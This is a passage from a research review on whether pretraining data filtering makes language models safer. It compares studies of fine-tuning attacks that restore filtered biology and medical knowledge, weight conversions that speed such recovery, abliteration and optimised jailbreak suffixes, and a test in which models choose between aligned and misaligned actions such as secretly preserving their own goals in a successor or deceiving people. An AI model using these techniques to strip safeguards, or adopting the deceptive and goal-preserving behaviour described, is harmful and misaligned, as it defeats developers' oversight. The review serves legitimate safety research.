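| O'Brien and colleagues: document filter | 6.9 billion | Baseline's accuracy on WMDP-Bio | Dual-use biology papers | More than 305 million | More than 0.055% |
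| Rathi and Radford: document filter | 1.8 billion | Baseline's loss on PubMed | PubMed | 1.5 times RMU | Shown only as a graph |
| Loss masking | 1.8 billion | Same | PubMed | 3 times RMU | Shown only as a graph |
| Token removal | 1.8 billion | Same | PubMed | 13 times RMU | Shown only as a graph |
| Shilov and colleagues: RMU | 254 million | Baseline's loss on biology | Biology text | 13 million | 0.26%* |
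| Filter for biology only | 254 million | Same | Biology text | 85 million | 1.7%* |
| Filter for biology and related subjects | 254 million | Same | Biology text | 92 million | 1.8%* |
| Glarou and Jaggi: document filter | 1 billion | Baseline's loss on PubMed | PubMed | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Document filter, then RMU | 1 billion | Same | PubMed | 0.15 million | 0.0007% |
| Token removal | 1 billion | Same | PubMed | 0.23 million | 0.0011% |
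| Document filter with suppression | 1 billion | Same | PubMed | 2.09 million | 0.010% |

Model size explains little of this range. Glarou and Jaggi's 224-million-parameter model is close in size to Shilov and colleagues' model, yet undoing document filtering took 0.12 million tokens for one and 85 million for the other, about 700 times as many.

A likelier reason is that the studies differed in how closely the test text resembled the pretraining text. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained their models on educational web pages but measured their loss on research articles. The unfiltered baseline had learned more medicine than the filtered model, but neither had seen many articles written in that style. During the attack, the filtered model could make up for its lack of medical knowledge by learning how research articles are worded and laid out. Shilov and colleagues pretrained their filtered model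 on Wikipedia with biology removed, so it already knew how encyclopedia articles are written and lacked mostly biology.

The small amount of data supports this explanation. At the average length of the papers in O'Brien and colleagues' attack, 0.10 million tokens is about 16 articles. The model couldn't learn much medicine from 16 articles, but it might learn their style. Fine-tuning the filtered model on physics papers instead could test this. If its loss on PubMed fell nearly as far, the measured amount of data needed for recovery would have little to do with medicine.

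The same reasoning helps explain why O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted fine-tuning for so long. Their attack was more than 100 times as large, relative to pretraining, as the one that undid Glarou and Jaggi's document filter. But their threshold was accuracy on questions about specific facts, which a model can't reach by learning style alone. The threshold was also harder to reach because their baseline had trained on 550 billion tokens, with extra scientific text in the final phase.

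The attacks also differed in intensity. Rathi and Radford tried learning rates across a hundredfold range and kept the one that restored the capability fastest in each model. The best rate differed by a factor of about three between model sizes. O'Brien and colleagues report a single learning rate. Measuring at one untuned rate could overestimate how much fine-tuning is needed to restore the capability, and the error could differ between models.

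Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these problems, but even they don't agree closely. Token removal took about 9 times as much fine-tuning data to undo as document filtering in Rathi and Radford's largest models, and about twice as much in Glarou and Jaggi's. Model size may explain part of the difference, because the ratio in Glarou and Jaggi's models rose from 1.3 to 2.2 as the models got larger. It seems fairly safe to say that token removal takes more data to undo, but not how much more.

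### The same model in different weights

These studies all treat the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore a capability as a sign of what a model has or hasn't learned. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, arguing that a model can contain no information about a task and still learn it almost immediately.

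Their simplest example has a single weight. The input x is either −1 or +1, and the correct answer is x itself. The model outputs a · x, and its developer releases it with a = 0. The output is then always 0 and carries no information about the answer. The squared-error loss is

½ (a − 1)²,

whose slope at a = 0 is −1. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 moves a from 0 to 1, and the model is perfect. It knew nothing about the task, but the input already contained everything it needed.

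Unlike the knowledge in this example, much real dangerous knowledge consists of arbitrary facts that nobody could work out from the question. But the example does show that a model without the information can still learn it quickly. A filtered model may know enough general biology to gain some of the missing capability with little fine-tuning.

Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs for every input. Gradient descent updates the weights directly, so two versions of a model that behave identically can learn at different speeds. A measurement of how much fine-tuning data restores a capability in one version may therefore not hold for another.

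Rosati and colleagues tested this on two of O'Brien and colleagues' models, the unfiltered one and the one with the stronger filter. They fine-tuned two versions of each model on WMDP-Bio questions, the released version and a converted version that gives the same outputs. The conversion requires no training data and very little computing power.

| Model | Updates to reach 60% on the training questions | Accuracy on training questions after 293 updates | Accuracy on unseen questions after 293 updates |
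|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, equivalent form | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, equivalent form | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

After conversion to an equivalent form, the filtered model learned the training questions as fast as the unfiltered model did. Converting the unfiltered model to a different equivalent form made it slower than the filtered one. Neither conversion changed what the model knew before the attack. The amount of fine-tuning needed to recover a capability therefore doesn't depend only on what a model knows, and a developer who measures it only on the released weights could overestimate it. In a separate test on a much smaller model that had gone through unlearning, the same kind of conversion cut recovery from 280 steps to 25, though only for one random seed.

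This is a serious objection to treating the measured amount of fine-tuning needed to recover a capability as a guarantee, but a weaker objection to filtering itself. Rosati and colleagues first call O'Brien and colleagues' results "simply artifacts" of how the weights represent the model. They later limit the conclusion to their own runs and budget, and say that filtering can still slow an attack. This narrower claim fits the evidence better.

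On the unseen questions, which come closest to Deeb and Roger's test, the filtered model's equivalent form scored 54.0%, compared with 60.0% for the unfiltered model as released. The conversion reduced the gap from 14.7 points to 6. With three runs per model, the remaining gap is about twice its standard error, so it is unclear whether any real difference is left. A conversion can speed up learning from the attacker's data, but it can't supply facts missing from those data. If the filter removed such facts, some gap on unseen questions should remain.

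Multiple-choice questions also make the scores hard to interpret. If the test came from the full WMDP-Bio set, a model that had only learned to choose the longest answer would score about 46%, slightly more than the filtered model did as released. Some of the improvement to 54.0% could then come from faster learning of such tricks. The cloze test would be more informative.

The reversed result is less convincing than the equalised one. O'Brien and colleagues measured the unfiltered model's accuracy on the full question set at 52.8% before any attack. If the unseen questions were similar, its score of 42.7% on them in the equivalent form means that fine-tuning made it worse at biology questions. That would suggest that an ill-suited training setup damaged the model, which a competent attacker would notice and fix. The update counts are also rough, since they are all multiples of 25, so the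 original difference between 125 and 150 may be a single interval between measurements.

The attack was also short and simple. It made 293 updates, about 3% as many as O'Brien and colleagues' attack, and used plain gradient descent, which applies one step size to every weight. Rathi and Radford used AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight separately and so might cancel some of the effect of a conversion. Rosati and colleagues say other optimisers need their own analysis, and recommend that anyone who publishes how much fine-tuning recovery takes also report the optimiser, the weights the attack could change, and the effort that went into tuning the attack. A stronger test would tune the attack separately for each form of both models, continue for thousands of steps, and score the models on cloze questions about facts missing from the attack data.

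## Why do the measures rank the same models differently?

Measures of control can disagree even when one team applies them to the same models, so differences between teams can't fully explain the disagreement. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, a follow-up to Maini and colleagues' work on safety pretraining, Dylan Sam and colleagues found that models scored better on one measure when the interventions began at the start of pretraining, but better on others when they began later.

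### When to start

Sam and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. They reused three of the earlier changes to the data: the rewritten pages, the refusal dialogues and the warning marker for unsafe passages. One model trained with these changes from the start. Two others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, then with the changes. The last trained only on safe text throughout (a 100% start), which amounts to strict filtering.

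The team generated text with ordinary decoding, which draws each token at random from the ten most likely ones, and with SafeBeam, a decoding method from Maini and colleagues. SafeBeam drops the half of its candidate continuations most likely to lead to the warning marker. Here it kept ten candidates at a time.

Sam and colleagues also fitted linear probes to each model's final layer, using 500 safe and 500 unsafe texts. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random unsafe text above a random safe one.

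| Measure | Start that did best |
|---|---|
| Probe on the final layer | 0% |
| Ordinary decoding, base model | 20% or 60% |
| Ordinary decoding, after instruction tuning | 20% or 60% |
| Ordinary decoding, after further training on mathematics | About 20% |
| SafeBeam, at all three stages | 0% |
| SafeBeam, against optimised jailbreak suffixes | 20% or 60% |
| Ordinary decoding, against the same attack | No clear difference |

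The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary decoding. The model with the best probe score was not the safest under ordinary decoding, but it was the safest under SafeBeam, except on prompts that an attacker had optimised.

The probe and SafeBeam probably agree because they rely on similar signals. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activations and a vector for that token. The marker's vector is therefore almost a linear probe for unsafe text, and pretraining on marked passages improves it. Consistent with this, an earlier start improved the probes only slightly in models trained without the marker, and more clearly in models trained with it. SafeBeam uses the marker's score to choose between continuations, but ordinary decoding doesn't, so a model can detect harmful text very well internally and still write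 it.

Sam and colleagues acknowledge that the models with an earlier start also saw more rewritten text and more refusals. The changes applied to all 600 billion tokens of pretraining in one model, the final 480 billion in a second, the final 240 billion in a third, and none in the fourth. The models also differed in general knowledge. On TriviaQA, a trivia test, the 0% model answered 12.7% of questions correctly, while the model trained only on safe text answered 6.0%.

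Sam and colleagues reply that timing must matter too, because safety did not rise steadily with the amount of altered data. The same pattern could appear if a moderate amount works best regardless of timing. To separate the two explanations, they would have to give every model the same number of altered tokens at different times.

In their much smaller experiment, Lu and colleagues tested whether the amount of safety text mattered by replacing 500 million tokens of repeated text with a single pass over the 219 million unique tokens. On harmful requests that resemble harmless ones, later preference training lowered the refusal rate by 35.3 points after the single pass and 35.7 after the full amount, compared with 51.2 for the model trained further on web text. More than halving the amount made little difference on these requests, but this may not hold for Sam and colleagues' models, which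 trained on altered text for hundreds of billions of tokens.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about filtering than it seems, because none of the four start times produces a model trained on raw web text. The safe-only model did worse than models trained on refusals and explanations of harm, but it might still be safer than an unfiltered model.

### Four measures of the medical models

Rathi and Radford's models show an even sharper reversal. In this table, 1 is the best rank and means the most accurate probe, the clearest separation between questions to refuse and questions to answer, or the most fine-tuning needed to restore the capability, depending on the measure. An equals sign marks a tie.

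| Pretraining | Probe: medical or not (1.8 billion parameters) | Probe: neurology or infectious disease (61 million) | Refusal training (1.8 billion) | Recovery cost (1.8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 1= | 2 | 4 |
| Document filtering | 2= | 1= | 4 | 3 |
| Loss masking | 2= | 3= | 3 | 2 |
| Token removal | 2= | 3= | 1 | 1 |

The ranks don't show how large the gaps between models are. Rathi and Radford describe all the filtered models as only marginally worse than the baseline on the first probe, so the four models nearly tie on that measure. The baseline comes last on recovery cost by definition, because it needs no fine-tuning to reach its own level.

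Document filtering does better than token removal at telling two medical fields apart, but worse on refusal training and on how hard the filtered capability is to recover. Someone could therefore justify either filter by choosing the measure that favors it.

### Recognising toxicity and steering away from it

In Li and colleagues' experiments, once 4chan text made up more than 10% of the corpus, the models kept getting better at answering whether a text was toxic, but their toxicity under steering, which had been falling, began to rise. The best share of 4chan text was 25% for recognition, 10% for steering, and 0% for a model with no further treatment.

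The models' own yes-or-no answers were the measure that kept improving. Li and colleagues fitted probes only to the models with 0% and 25% 4chan text, so probe accuracy might also have peaked at 10%, as steering did. In that case the probes and the steering would agree, and only the models' answers would differ. The evidence therefore doesn't establish a conflict between reading a model's activations and changing them.

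### Information that doesn't affect the output

One reason the measures disagree is that a probe can detect information that has little influence on what the model writes. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) looked for a way to predict when steering would work. The prompts, such as "Paris is the capital of", had one-word answers, and the main model was Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers.

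Billa compared two ways of extracting the answer from a layer. The logit lens applies the model's own output step to the layer's activations, as if it were the last layer. The non-linear probe first passes the activations through a small trained network that corrects them. On geography prompts, the non-linear probe reached 100% accuracy, while the logit lens reached 28% at its best layer. On sequences such as days of the week, the non-linear probe was right more than half the time by layer 1, but the logit lens didn't reach 10% until layer 19. Steering the sequences had no effect at layer 13 but worked at layer 24.

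The perfect geography score needs some caution because Gemma itself answered only 60% of those prompts correctly, so the probe may have learned some answers during its own training. Billa also writes that all five groups of prompts were readable but unsteerable in the middle of the network, but the detailed results support this for only three.

A simpler test in the same paper is more convincing. An ordinary linear probe classified the answers with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at early layers did nothing. Billa explains this by treating the rest of the computation as roughly linear. If C turns activations h into token scores, then adding a steering direction d gives

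C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d).

The steering raises the target word's score only if C(d) raises it. This is a different property of d from how accurately it separates two sets of texts.

The logit lens comes closer to measuring C(d), and it predicted steering well. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers, its peak accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. Part of this correlation comes from concepts where both numbers were near zero. Without them, it drops to about 0.5 in two of the five models but stays above 0.8 in the others.

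Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, found a similar gap in medical exam questions. The study looked at failures where a model goes wrong in a long chain of reasoning on a question it usually gets right. A probe recognised these failures with 71.6% accuracy, but none of 29 steering set-ups reliably corrected them. Across individual questions, the probe's confidence was uncorrelated with the effect of steering (−0.002). However, the probe's signal was weak to begin with, since always guessing the more common class would have scored 66.7%.

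Steering can also work where probing fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested function vectors, which are steering directions taken from a model's activations while it works through examples of a task. Some of them steered the model even though the logit lens didn't recover the right answer at any layer. In five of ten such cases, a more flexible probe also failed. A poor probe score on a filtered model therefore doesn't prove that the developer can't steer it.

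### When separation does predict steering

Prajjwal Bhattarai and Tuka Alhanai reached a more encouraging result in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They built steering vectors for 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety, and applied them to six chat models. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

|μ|² / (V⁺ + V⁻),

where μ is the difference between the average activations for wanted and unwanted answers, and V⁺ and V⁻ are the total variances within each group. It correlated at 0.76 with steerability, and at 0.74 after they controlled for the dataset.

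This can be consistent with Billa's finding, because the ratio contains information that a probe's accuracy misses. Suppose the activations vary along a single line, and both groups follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation. If the averages are four standard deviations apart, the ratio is 8 and the best probe is 97.7% accurate. If they are eight apart, the ratio is 32 and the best probe is more than 99.9% accurate. The ratio quadruples, but accuracy barely rises because it was already close to 100%. A probe that scores above 93% at every layer is therefore little help in finding the layer that is easiest to steer.

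The two papers also measured different effects. Billa measured the change in the probability of one target word. Bhattarai and Alhanai used multiple-choice questions and measured how fast the score of the wanted answer rose relative to the unwanted one as steering strength increased. They did not check whether the model still wrote fluently. A correlation of 0.76 leaves about 42% of the variance unexplained, and they don't claim that separation causes steerability.

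They also ran an experiment on synthetic data with known features, which bears on Li and colleagues' theory of entanglement. The ratio correlated strongly with how well the steering vector matched the true direction (0.91) and hardly at all with how much the features overlapped (−0.01). If real models behave similarly, the better probes in the 4chan model suggest that toxicity's direction is easier to estimate there, not that toxicity overlaps less with other concepts.

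A researcher could test this on Li and colleagues' six mixtures by computing the signal-to-noise ratio at the steered heads for each mixture and comparing it with the toxicity that remains after steering at equal loss. If the two measures ranked the mixtures alike, the apparent conflict would have come from the choice of measure and the missing probes. Any remaining disagreement would mean that the steered output depends on something that separation doesn't capture.

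### Broad and fine distinctions

The two probe columns in the table for the medical models differ because detecting a whole subject is easier than making distinctions within it. After token filtering, the models could still recognise medicine but were less able to tell its branches apart.

Sam and colleagues' probes also made a broad distinction between safe and unsafe text. The unsafe texts covered toxicity and many other harms, and the researchers say that specific dangers such as bioweapons would probably need additional work. A high score for separating safe from unsafe web pages is little evidence that the same model could tell a question about vaccine storage from one about spreading a virus.

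Rathi and Radford's refusal test also required a broad distinction, since the models had to refuse every health question. A harder version would train the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse questions about infectious disease and answer questions about neurology, with both probes fitted to the same models. That would remove the difference in model size and test the probes and the refusals on the same distinction. Token removal might then no longer rank first on refusal training.

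However, better measurement can't remove a conflict that comes from the task itself. If telling the fields apart requires facts that the filter removed, a more thorough filter will make fine control harder and restoration slower. The near-reversal between the second and fourth columns fits this explanation, but four models of mixed sizes are too few to establish it.

### Different starting levels

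Rankings also depend on whether a measure records how much a behaviour changed or where it ended up. In one of Li and colleagues' simpler tests, they put an instruction to be respectful and unbiased in the prompt:

| Model | ToxiGen before | ToxiGen after | RealToxicityPrompts before | RealToxicityPrompts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.40 | 32.12 | 31.15 | 31.00 |
| 10% 4chan | 49.50 | 29.07 | 46.08 | 24.84 |

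On ToxiGen, the instruction lowered toxicity by 20 points in the 10% model and by 9 in the clean model, which makes the 10% model look more than twice as controllable. But the 10% model's final toxicity was only 3 points lower than the clean model's. On RealToxicityPrompts, the instruction had almost no effect on the clean model, and the 10% model went from 15 points more toxic than the clean model to 6 points less toxic.

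The scale of measurement can be similarly misleading. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds of a word raises its probability from 50% to 73%, but only from 95% to 98%. Billa suggests that a ceiling effect like this hid how steerable gender was, because the target word "she" already had a probability of about 40%. That probability could still more than double, so the ceiling is unlikely to be the full explanation.

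The stage of training at which models are compared matters for the same reason. *Alignment Pretraining* compared models trained with and without filtering of text about AI, and found that most of the gap between them disappeared after post-training. Models that score similarly at that stage can still diverge with further training, so a developer who compares them only then could undervalue the filter. Maini and colleagues' models nearly all looked safe after safety tuning, but differed widely in safety after they were trained on mathematics.

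Reporting the capability level before and after each treatment, and again after some harmless fine-tuning, would clear up most of this confusion. For a finished model, the size of the drop matters only if it predicts how the model will respond to further treatment.

### Different costs held fixed

Every comparison holds some factor equal and lets others vary. Li and colleagues steered their models at equal strength, which did more damage to the 10% model. At equal loss, that model's advantage on RealToxicityPrompts nearly disappeared. Their prompting test avoids this problem because both models had a loss of 2.62 with the instruction in place. The 10% model was still ahead on both ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, so unequal damage can't explain its whole advantage. With prompting, its lead on ToxiGen was 3 points, compared with 17 under strong steering, but its lead on RealToxicityPrompts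 was about 6 points with either method.

Another reason is that Rathi and Radford tuned the attack for each model but not the refusal training. Their refusal column therefore shows how readily a model learns from one light course of training, while their recovery column shows the best result an attacker achieved. Tuning the refusal training for each model too, with a limit on how many harmless requests the model may refuse, would treat the developer and the attacker alike. The unfiltered baseline might then catch up on refusals without becoming any harder to attack.

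With an earlier start, models using SafeBeam refused slightly more harmless requests, although more of the answers they gave were helpful. Some of the 0% model's advantage could therefore come from refusing more often. SafeBeam always drops half of the candidates, however safe they are, so there is no obvious way to equalise refusals across models. A modified version could drop only candidates whose marker probability exceeds a threshold, with the threshold set for each model so that all of them refuse the same share of harmless requests.

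No experiment can equalise models on everything, though. Two models with the same loss on web text may be missing different abilities, and two with the same refusal rate may refuse different people. Some rankings will differ because people disagree about which of these side effects matters most.

### The developer and the attacker want opposite things

The same property can count as a success on one measure and a failure on another. A developer who relies on steering wants a small change in the activations to have a large effect on behaviour, while someone protecting published weights wants even a large change to have little effect. A vector that suppresses toxicity often increases it when subtracted instead of added. Bhattarai and Alhanai warn that their predictors could help people find the behaviours that are easiest to corrupt.

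Separate measurements show that a developer's ability to steer a model can differ from an adversary's ability to reverse that steering. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model that receives descriptions of the upcoming text through a separate channel. The model can use the channel to predict text, but nothing in the text can alter the channel's contents. The developer steers the model by changing the descriptions. Castillo and colleagues then let an adversary try to reverse the steering with either optimised prompts or soft prompts, which are input vectors that need not correspond to any words.

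Castillo and colleagues' model was about as steerable as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open chat model of similar size, but much harder for the adversary to steer back. A test of steering strength alone would have missed this difference. But the protection depends on keeping the adversary out of the control channel, and anyone with the weights can use that channel. The researchers didn't filter the target content out of their corpus, so their result shows that the two measures can differ, but not how filtering affects either one.

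An adaptive attack also changed the ranking in Sam and colleagues' experiment. For each attack, they used 500 optimisation steps to search for a suffix that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure". SafeBeam worked best with a start at 0% on ordinary harmful requests, but with a start at 20% or 60% against these suffixes. Sam and colleagues don't explain why the 0% start lost its advantage.

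The missing experiment for Li and colleagues' models is to steer them toward toxicity as well as away from it. If the 10% model also became toxic more easily than the clean one at equal loss, then 4chan text would have made it easier to steer either way for anyone who can change its activations. A developer publishing the weights would then face a trade-off between making toxicity easy to suppress and making it hard to elicit. Such aims don't always conflict. In Rathi and Radford's models, token removal made refusals easier to teach and medical ability harder to restore, probably because a model can learn to decline a medical question without knowing medicine, but can't answer one well without it.

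## Does it matter whether the filter removed knowledge or a tendency?

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can build lasting safeguards when it targets precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, that a model learns from a small subset of its training documents. They don't expect the same when it targets tendencies, such as writing abuse, trying to comply with harmful requests or following a particular set of principles. A model needs medical knowledge to answer a medical question well, for example, but it needs no special knowledge to write an insult. O'Brien and colleagues use this difference to explain why filtering worked for dual-use biology in their experiments but seemed to backfire in studies of toxic and harmful text by Li and colleagues and by Maini and colleagues.

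Li et al. and Maini et al. suggested that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour in order to avoid it. O'Brien et al. accept this for tendencies but not for knowledge. A model that never learned how to culture a pathogen can't explain how to do it, even if it doesn't understand why it shouldn't.

The share of documents a filter removes is weak evidence of whether a capability comes from a few documents. The stronger biology filter removed 8.42% of pretraining documents, and a filter on text about AI, which targeted a tendency, removed 9.30%. These shares depend mainly on how broad the word lists were. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) defines unlearning only for concepts and behaviours where retraining without a well-defined part of the data gives a meaningful comparison. That definition excludes skills a model learns from almost all of its training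 data, because there is no such part to remove.

Even for knowledge, "lasting" may be too strong a word. By one measure, Glarou and Jaggi needed very little medical text to undo document filtering, and Rosati and colleagues removed much of the filtered biology model's advantage by rewriting its weights in an equivalent form.

### A test on willingness to comply

O'Brien and colleagues tested their hypothesis on two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on unfiltered text and one on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. They attacked each model with prompts containing worked examples of compliance, prompts optimised to work on any request, changes to its activations, and fine-tuning on harmful answers.

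The filtered model was much more vulnerable to worked examples and only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning. Both models resisted the optimised prompts and the changes to activations fairly well. Their general abilities were similar, so a difference in overall competence is unlikely to explain the results.

The team also added other defences to each model. Circuit breaking was effective, with or without extra training to resist changes to the activations. Training the models to comply with harmful requests but give wrong instructions largely failed as a defence.

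The result for worked examples is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because a similar attack on the biology models had the opposite outcome, with the filtered models giving fewer correct answers than the unfiltered baseline. Sixteen solved biology questions can show a model how to answer, but they rarely contain the facts that another question requires. Examples of compliance, however, can supply everything a model needs to start complying. This difference doesn't explain why the filtered chat model was more vulnerable than the unfiltered one. Maini and colleagues suggest that it had never learned how to respond to unsafe text, which is plausible but untested.

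The scoring makes the fine-tuning result harder to interpret. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a refusal, how correct it was and how specific it was. A score that combines these mixes a model's tendency to refuse with its knowledge. Suppose an unfiltered model complies with 60% of requests with an average answer quality of 0.5, while a filtered model complies with 75% at a quality of 0.4. Multiplying compliance by quality gives 0.30 for both, although the filtered model complies more often. If the filter removed some useful facts, its slight advantage under fine-tuning could reflect worse answers rather than more refusals.

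*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) tested related models with an attack that removes the internal direction associated with refusing. Versions that combined filtering with rewritten text, warning tags and examples of refusal kept more of their refusals. This fits the view that a tendency to refuse depends on examples of refusing as well as on the absence of harmful text.

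### Familiar and unfamiliar words

Rathi and Radford attribute the difference between medicine and toxicity to vocabulary. In their account, a filtered model can recognise medical questions by their unfamiliar words, but toxic text mostly uses familiar ones. This explanation doesn't rely on a distinction between knowledge and tendencies.

Both accounts predict that filtering will work well for virology and poorly for toxicity. They differ on precise knowledge expressed in ordinary words, such as the questions a particular bank asks before it resets a password. O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis implies that a filter could remove this knowledge and make it hard to restore. Rathi and Radford's account implies that a developer would struggle to teach the filtered model to refuse questions about it, because nothing in those questions would be unfamiliar to the model.

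Abuse that consists mainly of slurs and forum slang is the opposite case. A model that never processed those words should learn to refuse such requests easily, but an attacker should also be able to teach it to be abusive with little data. The table extends the two accounts to all four combinations:

| | Unfamiliar words | Familiar words |
|---|---|---|
| Precise knowledge | Virology: easy to refuse, hard to restore | A bank's security questions: hard to refuse, hard to restore |
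| Tendency | Abuse in forum slang: easy to refuse, easy to restore | Polite contempt: hard to refuse, easy to restore |

The accounts are compatible because they concern different kinds of control. Familiarity should affect how easily the developer can teach refusals, and the need for precise facts should affect how much data an attacker requires.

The type of content filtered can't be the only thing that determines how much control a developer has. Rathi and Radford's token removal and document filtering targeted the same medical knowledge but had opposite effects on refusal training, so a filter that targets knowledge can still leave the developer with poor control.

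### Text about how AI systems behave

A different kind of filter removes descriptions of behaviour that the developer doesn't want the model to adopt. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues tested whether training on text about AI systems that deceive people or seek power makes a model more likely to choose such actions. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on about 550 billion tokens.

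The team trained one model on unfiltered text. For another, they removed documents that matched a list of AI terms or that negatively mentioned intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000. This removed most discussion of AI, including the neutral and favourable parts. They trained the other two models on unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

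The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. For example, an AI designing its successor could make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios the team had drawn from articles, but not those drawn from textbooks. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. "After" means after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with a prompt telling the model that it was an AI assistant.

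| Pretraining text | Articles, before | Articles, after | Textbooks, before | Textbooks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 41.0% | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 31.4% | 21.7% | 25.7% |
| Bad examples added | 50.8% | 26.8% | 40.1% | 19.1% |
| Good examples added | 9.2% | 12.4% | 5.9% | 9.6% |

Before post-training, the filtered model chose misaligned actions less often than the baseline, by 14 percentage points on the article scenarios and 18 on the textbook ones. Ignorance of AI alone can't explain this, because a model choosing at random would have picked the misaligned action 50% of the time. But adding good examples worked much better than filtering.

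How much of the filter's advantage survived post-training depends on the prompt. When the prompt didn't describe the assistant, the gap on the article scenarios fell to about 4 points. But the prompts used before post-training described the model as an AI, and with the most similar prompt after post-training, the gap was still almost 10 points.

The model with added bad examples improved by 24 points on the article scenarios and was then less misaligned than the filtered model, which hardly changed. Tice and colleagues compare this with Li and colleagues' finding that early exposure to toxic text makes toxicity easier to target later. But the timing or amount of exposure seems to matter. When the team added bad examples only during the last tenth of base training, the model made misaligned choices 46.8% of the time after post-training, more than the unfiltered baseline.

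The successful case also calls for caution, because the team trained only one model per condition. The model trained on bad examples from the start began making fewer misaligned choices early in the final phase of base training, even though the share of bad examples stayed the same, and the researchers could not explain why.

The experiment counts against a strict version of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis, because filtering reduced a tendency and much of the reduction survived post-training. The models also made misaligned choices at roughly the same rates after another 728 million tokens of harmless training on multiple-choice questions and Python code. These results don't show that the reduction would survive if someone deliberately trained the model to misbehave.

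This tendency may differ from toxicity because it depends partly on knowledge. A base model told that it is an AI may predict what an AI would do from what it has read about AI systems, so removing those descriptions changes the character it predicts. Consistent with this, the filtered base model's answers on a personality test were closer to chance than the baseline's, which the researchers attribute to a poor understanding of how an AI should behave. A filter that removed only accounts of AI misbehaviour might have a different effect.

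Adding the good examples to the filtered corpus worked about as well after post-training as adding them to the unfiltered one. But the examples explained why the AI rejected the misaligned option, and so described that option too. They therefore don't show that a model can learn to behave well without reading about bad behaviour. To test whether a model has to understand misbehaviour to avoid it, the team could compare these documents with ones that describe only the good action.

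The scenarios are also much simpler than real use. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* points out that Tice and colleagues did not test the most capable models, training for extended reasoning, or realistic agentic tasks. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports that the effects of related methods, which add documents late in training, persisted through reinforcement learning in some earlier work but tended to disappear during reasoning training in other work.

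### Persuasion and deception

Many harmful behaviours combine knowledge, general skill and a tendency. A scammer, for example, needs facts about the target, skill at writing convincingly and a willingness to lie. Under O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis, a filter might remove the facts if they appear in few documents, but it would do little to remove the willingness to lie or the writing skill, which a model can learn from advertisements, speeches and novels.

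A model may make a false statement because it lacks knowledge or because it tends to deceive. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) tested whether models trained to persuade could recognise their own fabricated claims, both when asked directly and when returned to the conversation where they had made them. Some fabrications were deceptive, but others arose because the model did not recognise that the claim was false. Models got worse at recognising their fabrications as persuasion training continued, and the pressure of the role could weaken recognition further.

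Filtering could reduce deception and increase falsehoods at the same time. A model without medical knowledge can't knowingly contradict a medical fact, but it may give more wrong answers by mistake. On a test that counted only false claims, the filter would appear to have made the model less honest.

*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) separates knowledge from tendency by asking each question in a neutral setting and again under pressure. The model counts as deceptive only if it contradicts under pressure a truth that it reliably states in the neutral setting. By this definition, deception requires knowing the truth, so removing that knowledge would eliminate the deception without making the model more honest.

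The same method trains each model on its own deceptive answers. Those answers don't exist before pretraining, so a filter can't remove them. The filter could remove stories and reports about lying, but these use ordinary words and also teach a model what lying is. O'Brien et al.'s hypothesis and Rathi and Radford's account would therefore both predict that filtering out deception works poorly.

### Separating content from measurement

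Most of the evidence for a difference between knowledge and tendencies comes from comparing studies that differ in both what they measured and the content they covered. For example, Li and colleagues measured steering and detoxification on toxic text, while O'Brien and colleagues mainly measured knowledge of biology before and after attacks. The next table compares filtered models with unfiltered ones, except for Li and colleagues, where it compares models trained with and without 4chan text.

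| Measure | Toxicity or harmful requests | Medicine or dual-use biology |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Slightly less accurate | Slightly less accurate |
| Steering | Less effective on most tests | No result |
| Detoxification or refusal training | Worse or about equal | Better with token removal, worse with document filtering |
| Worked examples in the prompt | More vulnerable | Less vulnerable |
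| Adversarial fine-tuning | Slightly more resistant | More resistant |

The apparent conflict is smaller when results are compared on the same measure. Probes and adversarial fine-tuning give results in the same direction for both kinds of content, though the size of the effect may differ. Only the attack with worked examples gives clearly opposite results.

A simple model shows why comparing across measures is a problem. Suppose that the effect of filtering is the sum of a part that depends on the content, A, and a part that depends on the measure, B. Comparing fine-tuning on biology with steering on toxicity gives

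(A for biology − A for toxicity) + (B for fine-tuning − B for steering).

One observed difference can't determine both parts. The real effects may not add up so neatly, which would make the comparison harder still.

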